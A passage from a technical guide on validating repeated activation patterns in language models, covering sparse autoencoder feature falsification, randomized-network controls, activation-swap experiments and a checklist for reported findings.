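Repeats in reasoning are especially easy to misread, because models often use the same few words when they check or revise their work. In *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested how far such words explain features that seem to represent reasoning. For each combination of model, layer and dataset, they chose the 100 features whose activations differed most between written reasoning and ordinary web text. They then found the tokens that activated each feature most strongly and inserted a few of them into 64-token passages of web text. One method put three of them at the start of the passage.

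In the 14 main combinations, this significantly raised the activation of 45% to 90% of the features. The increase was large, at least 0.8 standard deviations, for 23% to 66%. The effect was weaker in two older models, where as few as 43% of features responded.

These figures may be somewhat too high. Ma and colleagues classified each feature by its strongest response to any of several insertion methods, which makes finding an effect more likely. They also compared the altered passages with the unchanged originals. A comparison with passages containing randomly inserted words would have been stricter, since any odd word might change some activations.

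For features that did not respond to inserted tokens, a language model wrote two kinds of counterexample: text without reasoning that activated the feature to at least half its usual maximum, and paraphrases that kept the reasoning but brought the activation below 5% of that maximum. None of the 248 features tested this way met Ma and colleagues' criteria for a genuine reasoning feature. These strict criteria would also reject a feature that responds partly to reasoning and partly to its wording. Reasoning could also be spread over many features, which a test of single features can't detect.

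A repeated sequence might capture reasoning that no single feature does, but it needs the same two tests. If a rule seems to stand for a calculation, a check and a correction, one can insert "wait" and "let me check" into a recipe and see whether the rule appears, with random insertions for comparison. One can also paraphrase the text where the rule originally occurred and see whether it disappears. If both happen, the rule is probably a pattern of phrases.

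### Artefacts of the symbols

A repeat should still appear when k-means is rerun from new random starts or when a second dictionary is used. However, two dictionaries could agree well and both miss a rare computation. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some far more common than others. Three of the four types of autoencoder they trained explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, nearly all of them common.

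Korznikov and colleagues also trained autoencoders on real language models while holding some of the autoencoders' weights at or near random values. These autoencoders did almost as well as ordinary ones on standard tests, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 for how well a language model could describe their features, and 0.69 against 0.72 for how well single features detected known concepts.

A partly random dictionary is also a useful control for repeats. If a rule's occurrences still match one another under that dictionary, the similarity is in the activations and doesn't depend on the details of how the autoencoder was trained. This is evidence for the repeat, but the names of the trained features may still describe the computation badly.

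The next control is a network with random weights, because even the small recurrent network produced repeated states before training. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, found a similar problem in language models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They trained autoencoders on the trained models and on copies with randomized weights. They then had a language model describe 100 features from each autoencoder and measured how well the descriptions predicted where the features were active. For the larger models, the trained versions and the randomized copies often had similar scores.

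The features did differ. In the randomized models, they usually responded to one or a few tokens, while in the trained models they became less tied to particular tokens in later layers. Repeats are therefore best compared by counting the rules whose occurrences have different wording. If a randomized network gives as many of these rules as the trained one, they are poor evidence of anything learned. The randomized network needs its own clusters, and its weights should have the same mean and variance as the trained network's weights so that the activations have a similar scale.

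Finally, the repeat should occur in documents that played no part in fitting the clusters, choosing the settings or inducing the grammar.

### Whether the network uses the repeat

A repeat can pass all these tests and still have no effect on the output. Steering, code swapping and grafting have shown that single states can affect predictions. To test a repeated sequence, one can swap activations between its occurrences:

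1. **Choose pairs of occurrences with different wording.** In each pair, one is the recipient and the other is the donor. Both should have the same number of tokens, or one has to align them run by run.
2. **Choose a matched control for each recipient.** This is a stretch of the same length that does not follow the rule. It should come from a similar position in its document, and its activations should be about as far from the recipient's as the donor's are.
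3. **Swap in the donor's activations.** Run the network on the recipient's text and replace its activations over the whole stretch, at the layer that supplied the symbols. Then let the later layers run as usual.
4. **Measure the change in the output.** Compare the next-token probabilities with those from an unaltered run, both at the end of the stretch and over the next few tokens.
5. **Repeat with the control's activations,** and compare the two changes over many pairs.

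Matching donors and controls by their distance from the recipient in step 2 is essential, because occurrences of a rule have the same symbols and therefore similar activations. If donors are typically 10 units from the recipient and controls are 20, the controls will usually change the output more, even if the rule doesn't reflect a shared computation.

With cluster codes, the recipient and donor have the same centroid at every step. Swapping in the donor's activations therefore changes only the information that the symbols leave out, while swapping in a control's activations also changes the symbols.

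| Change from donor | Change from control | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Small | Large | The occurrences are interchangeable for the later layers, as a shared computation would predict |
| Small | Small | The output depends little on this layer at these tokens |
| Large, and the output fits the donor's text | Large, with no such pattern | The network may perform the same operation on different content |
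| Large, with no clear pattern | Large | The symbols leave out something important, or the rule covers several computations |

The third row matters because a shared computation can produce different outputs in different texts. Suppose a rule marks the point where a network retrieves the speaker's name, which is Anna in one text and Ben in the other. Replacing the activations in Anna's text with those from Ben's should make the network predict "Ben". This is stronger evidence than a small change in the output, but the expected output has to be specified before running the test.

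Swapping activations may change the output only slightly even when they are important. In a transformer, later tokens can also take information from the original stretch at layers below the swap, so the network may have a second copy of that information. Swapping at several layers at once can show whether it does.

A large change doesn't prove that the description of the symbols is right, either. Korznikov and colleagues tested whether features could make targeted changes to a model's output. The partly random autoencoders scored 0.73, and fully trained ones scored 0.72. Ma and colleagues give the example of a feature that only detects the word "wait". Strengthening it could make a model write "wait" and then check its answer, even though the feature doesn't represent checking.

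#### When strings and computations don't match

The same string can occur in two different computations. Suppose abc occurs 20 times where the network closes a quotation and 20 times where it closes a bracket. Of the 780 possible pairs, 400 mix the two, so the average change is hard to interpret. A table showing the change for each pair, with a row and a column for each occurrence, is better. If the changes are small within two groups and large between them, the rule needs splitting, probably with finer symbols.

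One computation can also produce two strings, such as abc and abd, if c and d are neighbouring clusters. Swaps between the two rules then change the output as little as swaps within each one. If many controls for abc come from abd, they will have little effect, and abc will appear to fail the test even if its occurrences share a computation. Controls with unusually small effects are therefore worth checking individually.

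#### Testing the sequence as a unit

If swapping all three steps of abc changes the prediction, the last step may account for the whole change, because it comes just before the prediction and may already contain the results of the other two. The test should therefore also swap each step alone and each pair of steps. If swapping c alone has the full effect, the result is not evidence that abc is a unit.

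Even if all three steps matter, they may contribute separately. One can test this with a mixed donor, which takes step a from one occurrence, step b from another and step c from a third. It has the same symbols as a real donor, so if it disrupts the output more, the steps probably depend on one another. The donors should come from texts on similar subjects, or the disruption may only reflect differences in topic.

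The order of the symbols does not show that one step causes the next. A recurrent network feeds each state directly into the following one, but in a transformer reading a fixed text, the activation at one token can't affect the next token's activation at the same layer, because attention carries information between tokens only on the way to a higher layer. If abc comes from layer 10, changing a at layer 10 won't change b or c. Testing whether the first step leads to the others requires changing the activation at its token in a lower layer, such as layer 6, and checking whether b and c still appear at layer 10.

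### Checklist for a reported finding

- Is the rule more common than in first-order surrogates, and not only in shuffled strings?
- Did the researchers correct for every rule and setting they tried, and test the rule on new documents?
- How many different wordings does the rule cover?
- Does it survive paraphrasing, and do a few inserted words trigger it elsewhere?
- Does it reappear with new cluster seeds or another dictionary?
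- Does a network with randomized weights produce as many rules with varied wording?
- Did the swaps include controls at a similar distance, and did the researchers predict the result in advance?
- Did they test the whole sequence as well as each step alone?
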